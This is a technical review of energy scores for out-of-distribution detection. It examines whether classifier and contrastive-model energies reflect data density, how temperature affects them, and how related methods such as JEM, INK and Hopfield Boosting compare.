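*Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) sets out the objection to the density claim. Li also co-wrote the original energy paper. The objection rests on the fact that adding the same amount to all of an image's logits raises the energy score but leaves the class probabilities and the cross-entropy loss unchanged. The amount can be any function c(x) of the image, and the loss is the same for every choice of c.

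For any density q(x), setting c(x) = log q(x) + E(x) makes the new energy score exactly log q(x). That density could be of CIFAR-10 photographs or of house numbers, and the classifier would make the same predictions. Adding 5 to each logit of the house number in Liu and colleagues' example would raise its energy score from 7.11 to 12.11, above the CIFAR-10 photograph's 11.19, without changing the loss or any class probability.

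Burapacheep and Li state the proof in terms of probabilities. A classifier outputs p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x). Multiplying the numerator and denominator by a function φ(x) leaves this output unchanged but changes the energy from −log p(x) to −log[p(x)φ(x)]. They conclude that energy "does not necessarily" reflect the log probability. That wording is right because the theorem shows only that cross-entropy permits a mismatch. A real network can't represent every φ(x), and other parts of training may determine φ(x) even though the loss does not.

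For a standard image classifier, it is possible to work out roughly how they settle it. The last layer computes each logit as

f_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i

where h(x) is the embedding, w_i the weight vector of class i and b_i a fixed number. The cross-entropy gradient for w_i is p_i(x) h(x), minus h(x) if i is the correct class. Added up over the classes, these gradients cancel, because the probabilities sum to one. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weight vectors, and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. The same goes for the b_i if they are subject to weight decay. (Optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, such as Adam, don't have exactly this property.)

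Once both sums are zero, the logits of every image average zero, and the energy score becomes

energy score = −(1/K) sum_i log p_i(x)

for K classes. So the missing constant does get fixed, but by weight decay, which has nothing to do with how common an image is. In such a network the energy score also contains no information beyond the class probabilities. The imaginary outputs (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4), which have the same probabilities and different energies, could not both occur.

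The score still differs from softmax confidence, because it depends heavily on how small the small probabilities are. Suppose a ten-class network gives each of the nine wrong classes a probability of one in a thousand. Its confidence is 0.991 and its energy score is 6.2. If each wrong class instead gets one in a million, confidence rises only slightly, to 0.99999, while the energy score doubles to 12.4. This sensitivity can be useful for detection, but the score isn't a density, since a very rare image can be easy to classify and a very common one can be ambiguous.

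### How far the gradient argument goes

Liu and colleagues' replacement argument relies on the tendency of cross-entropy steps to raise the energy score of correctly classified images. A small gradient step of size s on the logits changes the score by about

s × [p_y(x) − sum_i p_i(x)²]

The bracket is zero when all classes are equally likely, and only about 0.01 when the correct class has a probability of 0.99. Most training images are classified correctly for most of training, so training should raise their energy scores overall. This part of the argument is sound and gives some reason to expect familiar images to score high.

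A probability density must integrate to one, so it can rise in one place only by falling in another. JEM training includes a term that raises the energy of generated images, but cross-entropy has no such term. It compares the possible labels for each image and doesn't compare images with each other. A training step that raises the score of a ship may raise the score of a house number just as much, because the same weights produce both scores.

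The gradient also doesn't depend on frequency as a density would. Suppose an image is so ambiguous that half of the people labelling it would say "husky" and half "malamute". Once the network outputs 0.5 for each, the average gradient on its logits is zero, whether the training set contains one such image or ten thousand. The same holds for every image whose predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies, so at the ideal solution the gradient carries no information about density.

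### A trained density against an ordinary classifier

Liu and colleagues' comparison of their score with JEM suggests that training energy to follow the density more closely does not help it detect unfamiliar images. It should help if energy detects these images because it follows the density. The table combines their energy figures with others from Grathwohl and colleagues. All values are AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and Glow is a generative model trained to assign densities to images.

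| Model | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, without labels | Density | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| JEM | Density (same ranking as energy) | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM | Softmax confidence | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, JEM study | Softmax confidence | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy study | Energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

On house numbers, the energy score reached 67% with a network trained as a density model and 91% with an ordinary classifier. The two networks also differ in classification accuracy, so this comparison alone proves little.

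The two JEM rows are a cleaner test because they come from one set of weights. In those rows, using softmax confidence instead of density improved detection on all three datasets. Results from Liu and colleagues' own classifier also weaken any explanation of the 91% in terms of density. On the same house numbers, its softmax confidence had an AUROC of 91.9%, slightly above the energy score's 91.0%, even though they say that energy is aligned with the density and confidence is not.

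JEM's density is an approximation. The sampler takes only 20 steps and uses less noise than the theory requires, so the 67% may partly reflect poor density estimation. But Glow, whose densities can be computed exactly, did far worse. Although it was trained only on CIFAR-10, its AUROC of 5% means that it gave a house number a higher density than a CIFAR-10 photograph in 95% of pairs. Liu and colleagues' table doesn't show this failure, because its figures for a version of Glow trained with labels match Grathwohl and colleagues' results for softmax confidence. When scored by density, that version got 7% on house numbers.

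Even a correct density can mislead in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If that many numbers were drawn independently from a standard bell curve, the density would be highest where all of them are zero. Yet practically every sample would lie about 55 units from that point, because there is far more volume further out. A density score would rank the all-zero input above every real sample, even though that input would almost never occur.

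Grathwohl and colleagues ran a similar test with images whose values were all zero. The AUROC of the density was 0% for Glow and 51%, about chance, for JEM, compared with 99% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier. They suggested using the steepness of the log density around an image instead, since an isolated peak should have steep sides. On images of house numbers, this raised JEM's AUROC from 67% to 83%.

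JEM's density also varied with image features that matter little for recognizing the class. When Grathwohl and colleagues ranked the model's generated images, the 100 with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the highest-density images showed a centred object on a white background, while lower-density images had colourful backgrounds. House numbers are also visually simple, which may partly explain why density models accept so many of them.

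Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) give another explanation in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that ranking images by density is equivalent to ranking them by the output of an ideal classifier that separates training images from uniform random noise. The noise has the same density everywhere, so the ideal output is p(x) / (p(x) + λ) for some constant λ, and this output rises with p(x). An ideal classifier would give house numbers a low score if they never occur in the training data. A real classifier is unlikely to learn this, because it can tell photographs from noise without distinguishing ships from house numbers.

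### Length and direction of the embedding

If an ordinary classifier's energy doesn't measure density, its success needs another explanation. The formula for the last layer suggests one. Each logit can be written as

f_i(x) = ‖w_i‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos(w_i, h(x)) + b_i

and the energy score is the largest logit plus at most log K. So the score is high when the embedding is long and points in nearly the same direction as the weight vector of some class.

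Suppose every weight vector has length one and every b_i is zero. An embedding of length 12 with a cosine of 0.93 to its best class gives a largest logit of 11.2. The largest logit for a house number could be 7.1 because its embedding is shorter (length 7.6, cosine 0.93) or because it fits the class less well (length 12, cosine 0.59). The energy score is nearly the same in both cases. Softmax confidence also depends on the length, but it levels off near one once the logits are far apart, while the energy score keeps rising.

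Training favors long embeddings for familiar images. If the correct class already has the largest logit, lengthening the embedding widens the gap between that logit and the others, which lowers the loss. The loss never acts directly on unfamiliar images. Many of their embeddings will be shorter if they lack the patterns that the network has learned to detect. This tendency is plausible but could easily fail, for instance when an unfamiliar object has a strong texture that the network associates with a known class.

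Energy can fail in the same way as softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, can be arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Confidence can approach one only if the largest logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. If the logits average zero, the largest logit must then grow without limit too, and so must the energy score. Energy may still do better than softmax confidence on real photographs, but it has no general protection against extreme inputs.

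If embeddings h(x) can have any length, the energy does not define a probability density over them, because exp(−E) grows exponentially in the direction of a class weight vector. Its integral over all embeddings is therefore infinite, and no Z can normalize it. (The formula does define a density over images, because pixel values are bounded.) Scaling every embedding to length one removes this problem, and Burapacheep and Li prove that the density claim holds for a particular model of clusters on the sphere.

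### Changes in the embedding that leave the energy alone

The energy of a standard classifier can stay the same as an embedding moves away from the training data, whereas a density would fall in any direction. This is because movement within the null space of the last layer's weight matrix W changes no logit. *FEVER-OOD* argues that an unfamiliar image could therefore be far from every training image and still have the energy of a familiar one.

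Any score that reduces an image to one number gives some different images the same value, and so would a true density. The null space is a more serious weakness because an embedding can move any distance within it without changing the energy. Whether unfamiliar images move in those directions has to be tested, and ViM, a score that uses the part of an embedding outside the main directions of the training data, provides some indirect evidence. In Burapacheep and Li's tests on ImageNet, ViM had an average FPR95 of 24.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 38.4% for energy. But most of the gain came from textures, where it cut FPR95 from 45.8% to 10.5%. On the near-OOD set NINCO, it was slightly worse than energy, at 62.3% against 60.6%.

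Directions outside the null space can cause a milder version of the problem. If the embedding moves by a vector δ perpendicular to the null space, the logits change by at least σ_min‖δ‖, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W. If σ_min is 0.1, the embedding can move 10 units while the vector of logits moves only one. *FEVER-OOD* adds a penalty proportional to 1/σ_min to the training loss. An alternative penalty uses the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so that movements in different directions affect the logits more equally.

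To shrink the null space itself, the paper adds a linear layer that compresses the embedding before the classifier's last layer. But two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, and with ten classes their combined output still has only ten dimensions. At least 502 directions in a 512-dimensional embedding therefore still affect no logit, though the extra layer now removes most of them. If the layer improves detection, it must do so by changing what the rest of the network learns.

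The reported gains are moderate. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 50.96% to 42.77%, and AUROC rose from 88.06% to 89.98%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 39.33% to 36.50%. All the networks in these experiments were trained with synthetic outliers, so we can't tell from these results how much the remedy would help a classifier trained without them.

### After fine-tuning, energy follows a ratio of densities

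Fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers changes what the energy means, because the two hinge terms in the loss depend on E(x) itself. Adding c(x) to every logit now changes the loss, so training constrains the energy. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the optimal energy under this loss.

Take one image x, and let a be its density among training images and b its density among outliers. The two hinge terms contribute

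a [E(x) − m_in]² + b [m_out − E(x)]²

as long as the energy lies between the margins. This is smallest at the weighted average of the margins, E(x) = (a m_in + b m_out) / (a + b). With Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5,

energy score = 5 + 18a / (a + b)

An image that is equally common in the training and outlier sets gets a score of 14. An image nine times as common in the training set gets 21.2, and one nine times as common in the outlier set gets 6.8. The fraction a / (a + b) is the probability that the image came from the training set rather than the outlier set, if both are equally likely beforehand. This probability depends only on the ratio a/b.

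Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that the network can reach this ideal energy without making its class predictions any worse. This is possible because adding c(x) to every logit shifts the energy without changing the class probabilities. Cross-entropy therefore determines only the differences between the logits, which leaves the hinge terms to determine their overall level.

Even in the ideal case, a low energy after fine-tuning does not mean that an image is probable. Suppose image A has a density of 1 among training images and 0.1 among outliers, and image B has a density of 10 in both. B is ten times as common in the training data, but it gets an energy score of 14, while A gets 21.4, because the score depends on the ratio of the two densities. This usually helps detection, since the outliers are varied web images, and telling the known classes apart from those is much closer to the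 real task than telling them apart from random noise. The missing normalizer Z also matters less during fine-tuning, because the ratio does not contain it.

Outlier Exposure has a different ideal score. Writing r(x) for the probability that the image came from the training set, and p_max(x) for the highest class probability of an ideal classifier for familiar images, its softmax confidence becomes

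r(x) × [p_max(x) − 1/K] + 1/K

This score combines how familiar the image is with how clearly it belongs to one class. With ten classes, a dog image that is certainly familiar (r = 1) but equally likely to be either of two breeds scores 0.5. An image with r = 0.6 and p_max = 0.95 scores 0.61, so it ranks above the dog. The fine-tuned energy depends only on r(x), so it ranks the dog higher.

If the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers, r(x) is the best possible score, and the class information in Outlier Exposure can only distort it. If they come from a different source, r(x) may be wrong, and the class information may be a useful second check. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that energy fine-tuning, Outlier Exposure and a plain classifier of training images against outliers performed similarly when trained in the same way. This casts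 some doubt on the large advantage over Outlier Exposure that Liu and colleagues reported for energy fine-tuning.

The theorem applies only to a perfectly trained network with unlimited data, and only to images that could occur in at least one of the two sets. For any other image, a and b are both zero, and the loss does not constrain the energy. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole range of possible inputs, but no finite collection of web images does.

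## How is the energy score carried over to a contrastively trained embedding model?

A contrastively trained model outputs a vector for each input and has no class logits. The "classes" in the InfoNCE softmax exist only during training, so afterwards the energy score has no fixed set of outputs to sum over.

The embedding vectors also usually have length one. *Improving OOD Generalization of Pre-trained Encoders via Aligned Embedding-Space Ensembles* (Peng, Khoeini and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an InfoNCE encoder maps every input to a point on the unit sphere. An ordinary classifier's energy score can benefit from the shorter embeddings of unfamiliar images, but that signal is lost when every embedding has the same length.

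Only the direction of the embedding is left, so the score needs reference vectors r_1 to r_N to compare that direction with:

S(z) = T log sum_j exp(r_j · z / T)

Here z is the embedding of the input and T is the scoring temperature. If the reference vectors also have length one, r_j · z is a cosine similarity, and S is the usual energy score with similarities in place of logits. S lies between the largest similarity and that similarity plus T log N, which is 0.23 for ten reference vectors and T = 0.1.

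### Where the reference vectors come from

With labelled training images, class prototypes are the obvious reference vectors. A simple way to compute a prototype is to average the embeddings of a class and scale the result to length one. Burapacheep and Li instead update the prototypes as a running average during training, keeping half of the old value at each update for CIFAR-100.

CLIP can use embedded class names as reference vectors, which requires no labelled images. Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi (2023), in *AutoCLIP*, describe the usual procedure, which inserts each class name into several templates, such as "A photo of a car" and "A drawing of a car", embeds all the sentences, and averages the embeddings for each class. Their pseudocode doesn't scale the average back to length one, so a class whose sentence embeddings differ more gets a shorter reference vector, which shrinks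 its similarities to all images.

AutoCLIP replaces the plain average with template weights that it chooses separately for each image. It sets these weights with one gradient step that raises the log-sum-exp of the similarities, which is the energy score. The step is meant to improve classification, and accuracy rose by 0.45 percentage points on average. Using it in an OOD detector would be risky because it also raises the score of unfamiliar images.

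Stored training embeddings work without labels or class names, but comparing an image with them takes longer because there are many more of them than prototypes. Burapacheep and Li timed a nearest-neighbour search through 1.2 million ImageNet embeddings at about 336 microseconds per image. Their own score, which compares an image with 1,000 prototypes, took about 0.27 microseconds.

The last common choice is to train a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings and use its weight vectors. These can have any length, and the classifier may also add a constant to each logit. Cross-entropy still doesn't fully determine the energy, since adding the same vector v to every weight vector adds v · z to every logit and changes no probability. But because the embeddings are frozen, the undetermined part can only be a linear function of z plus a constant, whereas in a network trained end to end it can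 be any function of the image.

Whichever reference vectors are used, they must come from the same model as z or from a partner trained jointly with it, as CLIP's text encoder was. Peng and colleagues build on a theoretical result that, under idealized conditions, two InfoNCE encoders trained from different random seeds learn the same embeddings up to a rotation. The rotation doesn't change similarities between embeddings from the same model, but it makes similarities between embeddings from different models meaningless. When Peng and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five handwritten-digit encoders without aligning them, the result was worse than a single encoder.

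### What the score adds to the softmax probabilities

Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.17 to three reference vectors, and another image has 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. Each similarity is 0.15 lower for the second image, so softmax gives both images the same probabilities at any temperature.

| T | Softmax confidence, both images | Energy score, first image | Energy score, second image |
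|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99999 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.345 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.317 | 1.167 |

The energy score ranks the first image as more familiar by a margin of 0.15 in every row, and so does the largest similarity.

The extra information has a simple form. Since p_j = exp((r_j · z − S)/T), we have S = r_j · z − T log p_j for every j. Averaging over all N reference vectors gives

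S(z) = r̄ · z − (T/N) sum_j log p_j

where r̄ is the average reference vector. The second term depends only on the softmax probabilities. The first term, the similarity to r̄, is the only thing the energy score adds to them. It is 0.217 for the first image and 0.067 for the second.

If the reference vectors are spread evenly around the sphere, r̄ is zero. The energy score then depends only on the softmax probabilities, as it does in a classifier whose logits average zero. Some training methods encourage this spread. For example, CIDER, an earlier method that Burapacheep and Li build on, adds a loss term that pushes class prototypes apart. Embedded class names are less likely to average to zero, because they are all short descriptions of pictures and presumably share a common direction.

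The example also favours the energy score because it lowers all three similarities by the same amount. When an embedding turns away from all three reference vectors equally, its similarities typically shrink by a common factor instead. For example, halving 0.30, 0.18 and 0.17 gives 0.15, 0.09 and 0.085. At T = 0.01, softmax confidence then falls from 0.99999 to 0.996, so confidence also ranks the two images correctly.

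### Prototypes and the density of embeddings

Burapacheep and Li call the prototype version of the score Intrinsic Likelihood (INK) and show that it can be an exact log density. They train their network on labelled images, using a cross-entropy loss over each image's similarities to the class prototypes, with the similarities divided by a training temperature. This loss compares images with prototypes, whereas InfoNCE compares examples with each other.

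The result rests on the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart on the sphere of a round bell curve. For a class c with prototype μ_c of length one, the density of an embedding z is

p(z | c) = A(κ) exp(κ μ_c · z)

The concentration κ determines how tightly the class clusters around its prototype, and A(κ) makes the density integrate to one over the sphere. For a given number of dimensions, A depends only on κ. If all C classes have the same κ and are equally common, the overall density is

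p(z) = (A(κ)/C) sum_c exp(κ μ_c · z)

Setting T = 1/κ turns the sum into the one inside the energy score. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T then gives

S(z) = T log p(z) + T log(C / A(1/T))

The last term is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by S is the same as ranking them by density. This holds because all classes share one A(κ). If some classes were more tightly clustered than others, each would have its own factor inside the sum.

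Unequal class sizes are easier to handle. Burapacheep and Li multiply each exponential by the share of training images in that class:

S(z) = T log sum_c p(c) exp(μ_c · z / T)

The correction is small at low temperatures. At T = 0.05, halving the size of a class has the same effect as lowering its similarities by 0.035.

The density in this result is over embeddings, not images. Many different images can share one embedding. If the encoder places an image of a house number next to the "ship" prototype, that image gets a high density no matter how rare such images are in the training data. Even a perfect density model of the embeddings would not correct that error.

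Training also doesn't guarantee that the embeddings follow the assumed distribution. Burapacheep and Li describe their loss as maximum likelihood, but it maximizes the probability of the label given the embedding, p(y | z), which does not determine p(z), as in an ordinary classifier. Fixing the vectors' length and the prototypes determines S, but the embeddings' actual density can still differ from the one S represents.

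A rough calculation suggests that the clusters are much tighter than the training temperature implies. The CIFAR networks were trained at a temperature of 0.1, which corresponds to κ = 10. In 128 dimensions, a von Mises-Fisher cluster with κ = 10 covers nearly the whole sphere. Its members have an average similarity of about 0.08 to their prototype, while the similarities of random directions to that prototype average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. No classifier could reliably tell 100 such clusters apart, and more dimensions would make it harder. Yet the CIFAR-100 network's embeddings supported a classification accuracy of 74%, so its clusters must be much tighter. For an average similarity of 0.9, κ would have to be about 600, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.0017.

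The score can still rank images well. When an embedding is near a single prototype, that prototype's term dominates the sum, and S almost equals the embedding's similarity to that prototype. Any shared concentration κ then gives the same order. The assumed κ matters mainly for embeddings that lie between several prototypes.

The choice of temperature raises a related problem, because the theory requires the scoring temperature to equal 1/κ. Burapacheep and Li write that the best value in their tests "roughly matches the training-time temperature", but they report 0.1 for training on CIFAR and half that, 0.05, for scoring. They give no training temperature for their ImageNet network. They chose 0.05 by adding speckle noise to familiar images and finding the temperature that best separated the noisy copies from the originals. This is a sensible way to validate the choice, but it selects for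 detecting noise and doesn't test whether S is a log density.

Changing the temperature by a factor of two can reverse the ranking of two embeddings. Suppose embedding A has similarities of 0.60 and 0 to two prototypes, and embedding B has 0.55 to both. At T = 0.1, A scores 0.600 and B scores 0.619. At T = 0.05, A still scores 0.600, but B drops to 0.585. Both temperatures give valid densities on the sphere, but the training temperature implies at most one of these densities.

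### Stored embeddings and nearest neighbours

With stored training embeddings as reference vectors, the same algebra gives a kernel density estimate. This is a standard way to estimate a density without assuming an overall shape: place a small bump on each training point and average the bumps. Here each bump is a von Mises-Fisher density centred on a training embedding x_j, so

S(z) = T log [ (1/N) sum_j A(1/T) exp(x_j · z / T) ] + constant

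The classes no longer need any particular shape, because T now sets the width of the bumps. But 50,000 training images are few for a kernel estimate in hundreds of dimensions. The formula therefore justifies reading S as a measure of how crowded the neighbourhood of z is, but gives weaker support for reading it as an accurate density.

For vectors of length one, x_j · z = 1 − ‖z − x_j‖²/2, so the score can also be written as

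S(z) = 1 + T log sum_j exp(−‖z − x_j‖² / (2T))

Each term is a Gaussian bump with variance T, so on the unit sphere the energy score is a distance score. As T goes to zero, the closest stored embedding dominates and S becomes one minus half the squared distance to it. This gives the same ranking as the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. With prototypes in place of stored embeddings, the limit is the distance to the closest prototype, which is what the Mahalanobis score would be on the same vectors if the training data scattered equally in all directions.

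For contrastive models, energy and distance scores summarize similar distances in different ways. Energy takes a soft minimum, the nearest-neighbour score takes the k-th smallest, and the Mahalanobis score gives some directions more weight than others. This description of energy holds only if the reference vectors r have equal length. For a unit-length embedding z, r · z = (1 + ‖r‖² − ‖r − z‖²)/2, so when a linear classifier supplies the reference vectors, classes with longer weight vectors get a larger dot product at the same distance.

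When the reference set is large, the temperature must be very low for the nearest neighbour alone to determine S. With N = 50,000, log N is 10.8, so S can exceed the largest similarity by up to 1.08 at T = 0.1 and still by up to 0.11 at T = 0.01.

Suppose image A has a similarity of 0.9 to one of 50,000 stored embeddings and 0 to the rest, while image B has a similarity of 0.7 to 1,000 of them and 0 to the rest.

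| Image | Closest neighbour | S at T = 0.1 | S at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.77 |

At T = 0.1, B scores higher because it has many moderately close neighbours. For A, the one close neighbour has a weight of exp(9), or 8,103, and the 49,999 unrelated embeddings together contribute about six times as much to the sum. At T = 0.01, the close neighbour contributes almost all of the sum, and A scores higher. Raising the temperature has much the same effect as raising k in the k-nearest-neighbour score, which ranks A above B for k = 1 and B above A for k = 50.

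### Hopfield energy

The stored-embedding score also has a separate origin in research on associative memory. A modern Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and, given a query, retrieves a stored pattern that resembles it. Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the network's energy as follows (in the notation used here, where T replaces their inverse temperature 1/β):

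E_H(z) = −S(z) + ‖z‖²/2 + T log N + M²/2

M is the length of the longest stored pattern. When all vectors have length one, the last three terms add up to the constant 1 + T log N, so negative Hopfield energy and S rank inputs in the same order.

Hofmann and colleagues credit Zhang and others (2023) with first using this energy for OOD detection. SHE, a method of this kind, is much simpler than the full formula. According to Burapacheep and Li, it stores one average vector per class, computed from correctly classified training images, and scores an input by its dot product with the vector of the predicted class. With a single reference vector, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the temperature has no effect.

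Hopfield Boosting, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, uses the energy during training as well, together with auxiliary outliers. Let a be the sum of exponentials over stored familiar embeddings and b the sum over stored outlier embeddings. The training energy is

E_b(z) = T log a + T log b − 2T log(a + b) = T log [ q (1 − q) ]

where q = a / (a + b). If both sets are equally likely beforehand and each has the Gaussian-bump density described above, q is the probability that z is familiar. E_b is highest at q = 0.5, on the boundary between the two sets, and falls towards minus infinity as q approaches 0 or 1. Minimizing it moves embeddings away from the boundary.

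Hofmann and colleagues use the same quantity to choose which outliers to train on, sampling each one with a probability proportional to q(1 − q). An outlier exactly on the boundary is about 25 times as likely to enter a batch as one with q = 0.01. Most images in a broad outlier collection look nothing like the known classes, so with uniform sampling, most of the training would be on easy cases.

The network has two branches. One computes class logits for the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other computes the unit-length embeddings for E_b. Compared with the best earlier method that trains on outliers, the reported FPR95 fell from 2.28% to 0.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.74% to 36.60% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it fell to 7.94%, from 11.76% according to the abstract or 11.38% according to the introduction. These gains come from combining a new loss with a new way of choosing outliers, so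 they don't measure how well Hopfield energy works as a score for a normally trained network.

### Does InfoNCE determine the energy?

In the INK network, the training loss and the score use the same prototypes. An InfoNCE model has no prototypes during training, so one has to ask what its similarities mean at all. Let x be the anchor, the example for which the model must find the match, and let v be a candidate. Write f(x, v) for the similarity divided by the training temperature. The ideal f is

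f(x, v) = log [ p(v | x) / p(v) ] + c(x)

where c(x) can be any function of the anchor. The ratio measures how much more often v occurs as a match for x than it occurs in general. The loss leaves c(x) open for the same reason that cross-entropy ignores a shift of all the logits.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) states this result with the letters swapped, so the anchor is y and the free term is c(y). The paper's final formula for the bound sums over the wrong variable, but the derivation above it shows that y is the anchor. For the free term, the paper cites *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018), which compares a loss that ranks candidates, as InfoNCE does, with one that classifies them. It proves that the ranking loss recovers the right parameters under weaker assumptions than the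 classification loss.

The consequence for the energy score is awkward. Take N reference vectors at random from the candidates, set the scoring temperature equal to the training temperature, and average exp(f) over them:

average of exp(f(x, v)) ≈ exp(c(x)) × sum_v p(v) [ p(v | x) / p(v) ] = exp(c(x))

The p(v) cancels and the probabilities p(v | x) sum to one, so the energy score divided by T is log N + c(x). What the model learned from InfoNCE about which examples belong together drops out, and the score depends on x only through c(x), which the loss does not determine.

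*Arrive and Survive* (2026), a paper on training agents to reach goals safely, corrects for the same term, c(x), because it prevents scores from being comparable between different actions. The correction subtracts the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over random candidates. Up to a constant, the subtracted quantity is the one that an energy-based OOD detector uses.

Choosing a loss that determines c(x) wouldn't help. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a change to InfoNCE so that the model learns the ratio exactly, which means c(x) = 0. The energy score over random references would then be the same for every familiar input. Poole and colleagues discuss another loss with a unique optimum, f = 1 + log of the ratio, for which the average of exp(f) is the constant e. In both cases the score doesn't measure how common an input is.

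In real contrastive models, the free term is more constrained than in theory. The similarity is a cosine divided by a temperature, so the model can't add an arbitrary number to it. Many models also apply the loss in both directions. CLIP, for example, learns to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The ratio is the same both ways, since p(v | x)/p(v) = p(x | v)/p(x). If a single f is ideal in both directions, its free term must therefore be a constant that depends on neither the image nor the caption.

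For CLIP this gives the energy score a useful meaning, provided that the reference vectors are embedded class names instead of random captions. In the ideal case,

S(x)/T = log sum_j [ p(r_j | x) / p(r_j) ] + constant

where r_j stands for the caption with class name j. The score is high if at least one of the listed captions fits the image much better than it fits an average image. It is not a density of images, since even a very common picture should score low if no listed caption fits it. But because OOD for CLIP means outside the listed classes, the ratio is more relevant here than a density. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.15 between the two images in the earlier example would mean that the captions fit the first image about three million times better, relative to their base rates. A number that large is a reason not to take the ideal case literally.

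For models trained on images alone, the loss may even push the score the wrong way. For an image q with match k_0, InfoNCE can be written as

L = −cos(q, k_0)/τ + log sum_j exp(cos(q, k_j)/τ)

The last term is the energy score of q divided by τ, with the examples in the comparison as reference vectors. In training, these include another crop of the same photograph, which raises the score. A detector's stored embeddings include no such crop of a new test image, so they correspond to the non-matches. Training lowers the similarity of familiar images to non-matches, but doesn't directly do so for unfamiliar images. The argument that training raises the energy score of familiar images is therefore plausible for softmax classifiers but doesn't carry over to InfoNCE. Familiar images can still score higher if the network groups similar photographs together even though training pushes different photographs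 apart.

### Contrastive learning as an energy-based model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, offer a more favourable reading. They define a joint density over pairs of images,

p(x, x′) = exp(g(x) · g(x′)) / Z

where g is the encoder. Replacing the second image with a class weight vector turns this into the joint energy-based model of Grathwohl and colleagues. Summing over x′ gives the density of a single image, and Wang and colleagues approximate its logarithm, up to a constant, by a log-sum-exp over K images drawn from the data. That is the energy score with stored embeddings (at T = 1). If the joint density were right, a higher score would mean a more probable image.

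Whether it is right depends on training. Full maximum likelihood would contrast real pairs with pairs generated by the model, much as JEM training does with single images. Wang and colleagues show that InfoNCE approximates this in two steps. First, given an anchor, it draws the second image from the data instead of the model and corrects for the difference by weighting each candidate by exp(f), which is called importance sampling. Second, it also draws the anchor from the data, but does not correct for the difference from the model's own density.

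That uncorrected replacement removes the part of training that would shape p(x). Only the gradient of log p(x′ | x) remains, which is consistent with the free term c(x) in the ideal similarity function. Wang and colleagues show that the same replacement turns the joint energy-based model into an ordinary cross-entropy classifier, and they blame it for the failure of such classifiers to generate realistic images. The criticism applies equally to an InfoNCE encoder. Deriving the loss as an approximation to an energy-based model explains where the energy comes from, but the approximation omits the step that would make the energy a density.

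Their experiments don't fill this gap. The images were generated from a contrastive encoder after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to increase its loss. On CIFAR-10, the generated images reached 9.61 on the Inception score, a common measure of image quality, compared with 8.76 for the joint energy-based model. But the sampler that produced them lowers the log-sum-exp among the generated images to spread them out. A sampler that raises it, while also moving each image away from a chosen match, reached only 5.37.

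Metzen and colleagues add a similar caveat to their use of energy with CLIP. They note that the density interpretation works best for classifiers trained to have low energy on real data and high energy elsewhere, but CLIP was not trained this way. Raising the log-sum-exp still improved classification more than the alternatives they tried, including the mean, the maximum and the entropy. They also give a simpler explanation for the improvement that doesn't involve density. Log-sum-exp is a compromise between the mean and the maximum, so it favours the best-fitting classes without ignoring the others.

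## What does the temperature do?

At scoring temperature T, the energy score minus the constant T log K lies between the mean and the largest of the K logits. It is close to the largest logit when T is low and close to the mean when T is high. When the logits are cosine similarities, the choice of T can determine whether a familiar input scores higher than an unfamiliar one.

### Training temperature and scoring temperature

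The training temperature τ affects what the network learns. Suppose an image has a similarity to its correct class that is higher by g than its similarity to each of the N − 1 other classes. Softmax then gives the correct class a probability of p if

g = τ log [ (N − 1) p / (1 − p) ]

With 100 classes, a probability of 0.99 requires a lead of 9.2 at τ = 1, 0.92 at τ = 0.1 and 0.092 at τ = 0.01. An ordinary classifier can reach a lead of 9.2 because its logits have no upper limit, but cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2. As the probability approaches one, widening the lead barely reduces the loss, so a network trained at a lower τ can end up with smaller differences between similarities.

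The scoring temperature T comes in after training. It leaves the embeddings alone and only changes how the score combines their similarities. What matters is the size of T relative to the differences between the logits. If S_T(f) is the energy score of the logits f at temperature T, then multiplying every logit by a constant a gives

S_T(a f) = a S_{T/a}(f)

The effect of T = 1 depends on how the logits are scaled. CLIP's logits are 100 times its cosine similarities, so scoring the logits at T = 1 gives the same ranking as scoring the raw similarities at T = 0.01. Scoring the raw similarities at T = 1 gives the same ranking as scoring the logits at T = 100. Some programs return similarities and others return scaled logits, so someone who copies a temperature from one program to another can easily apply it at the wrong scale.

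### From the largest logit to the mean logit

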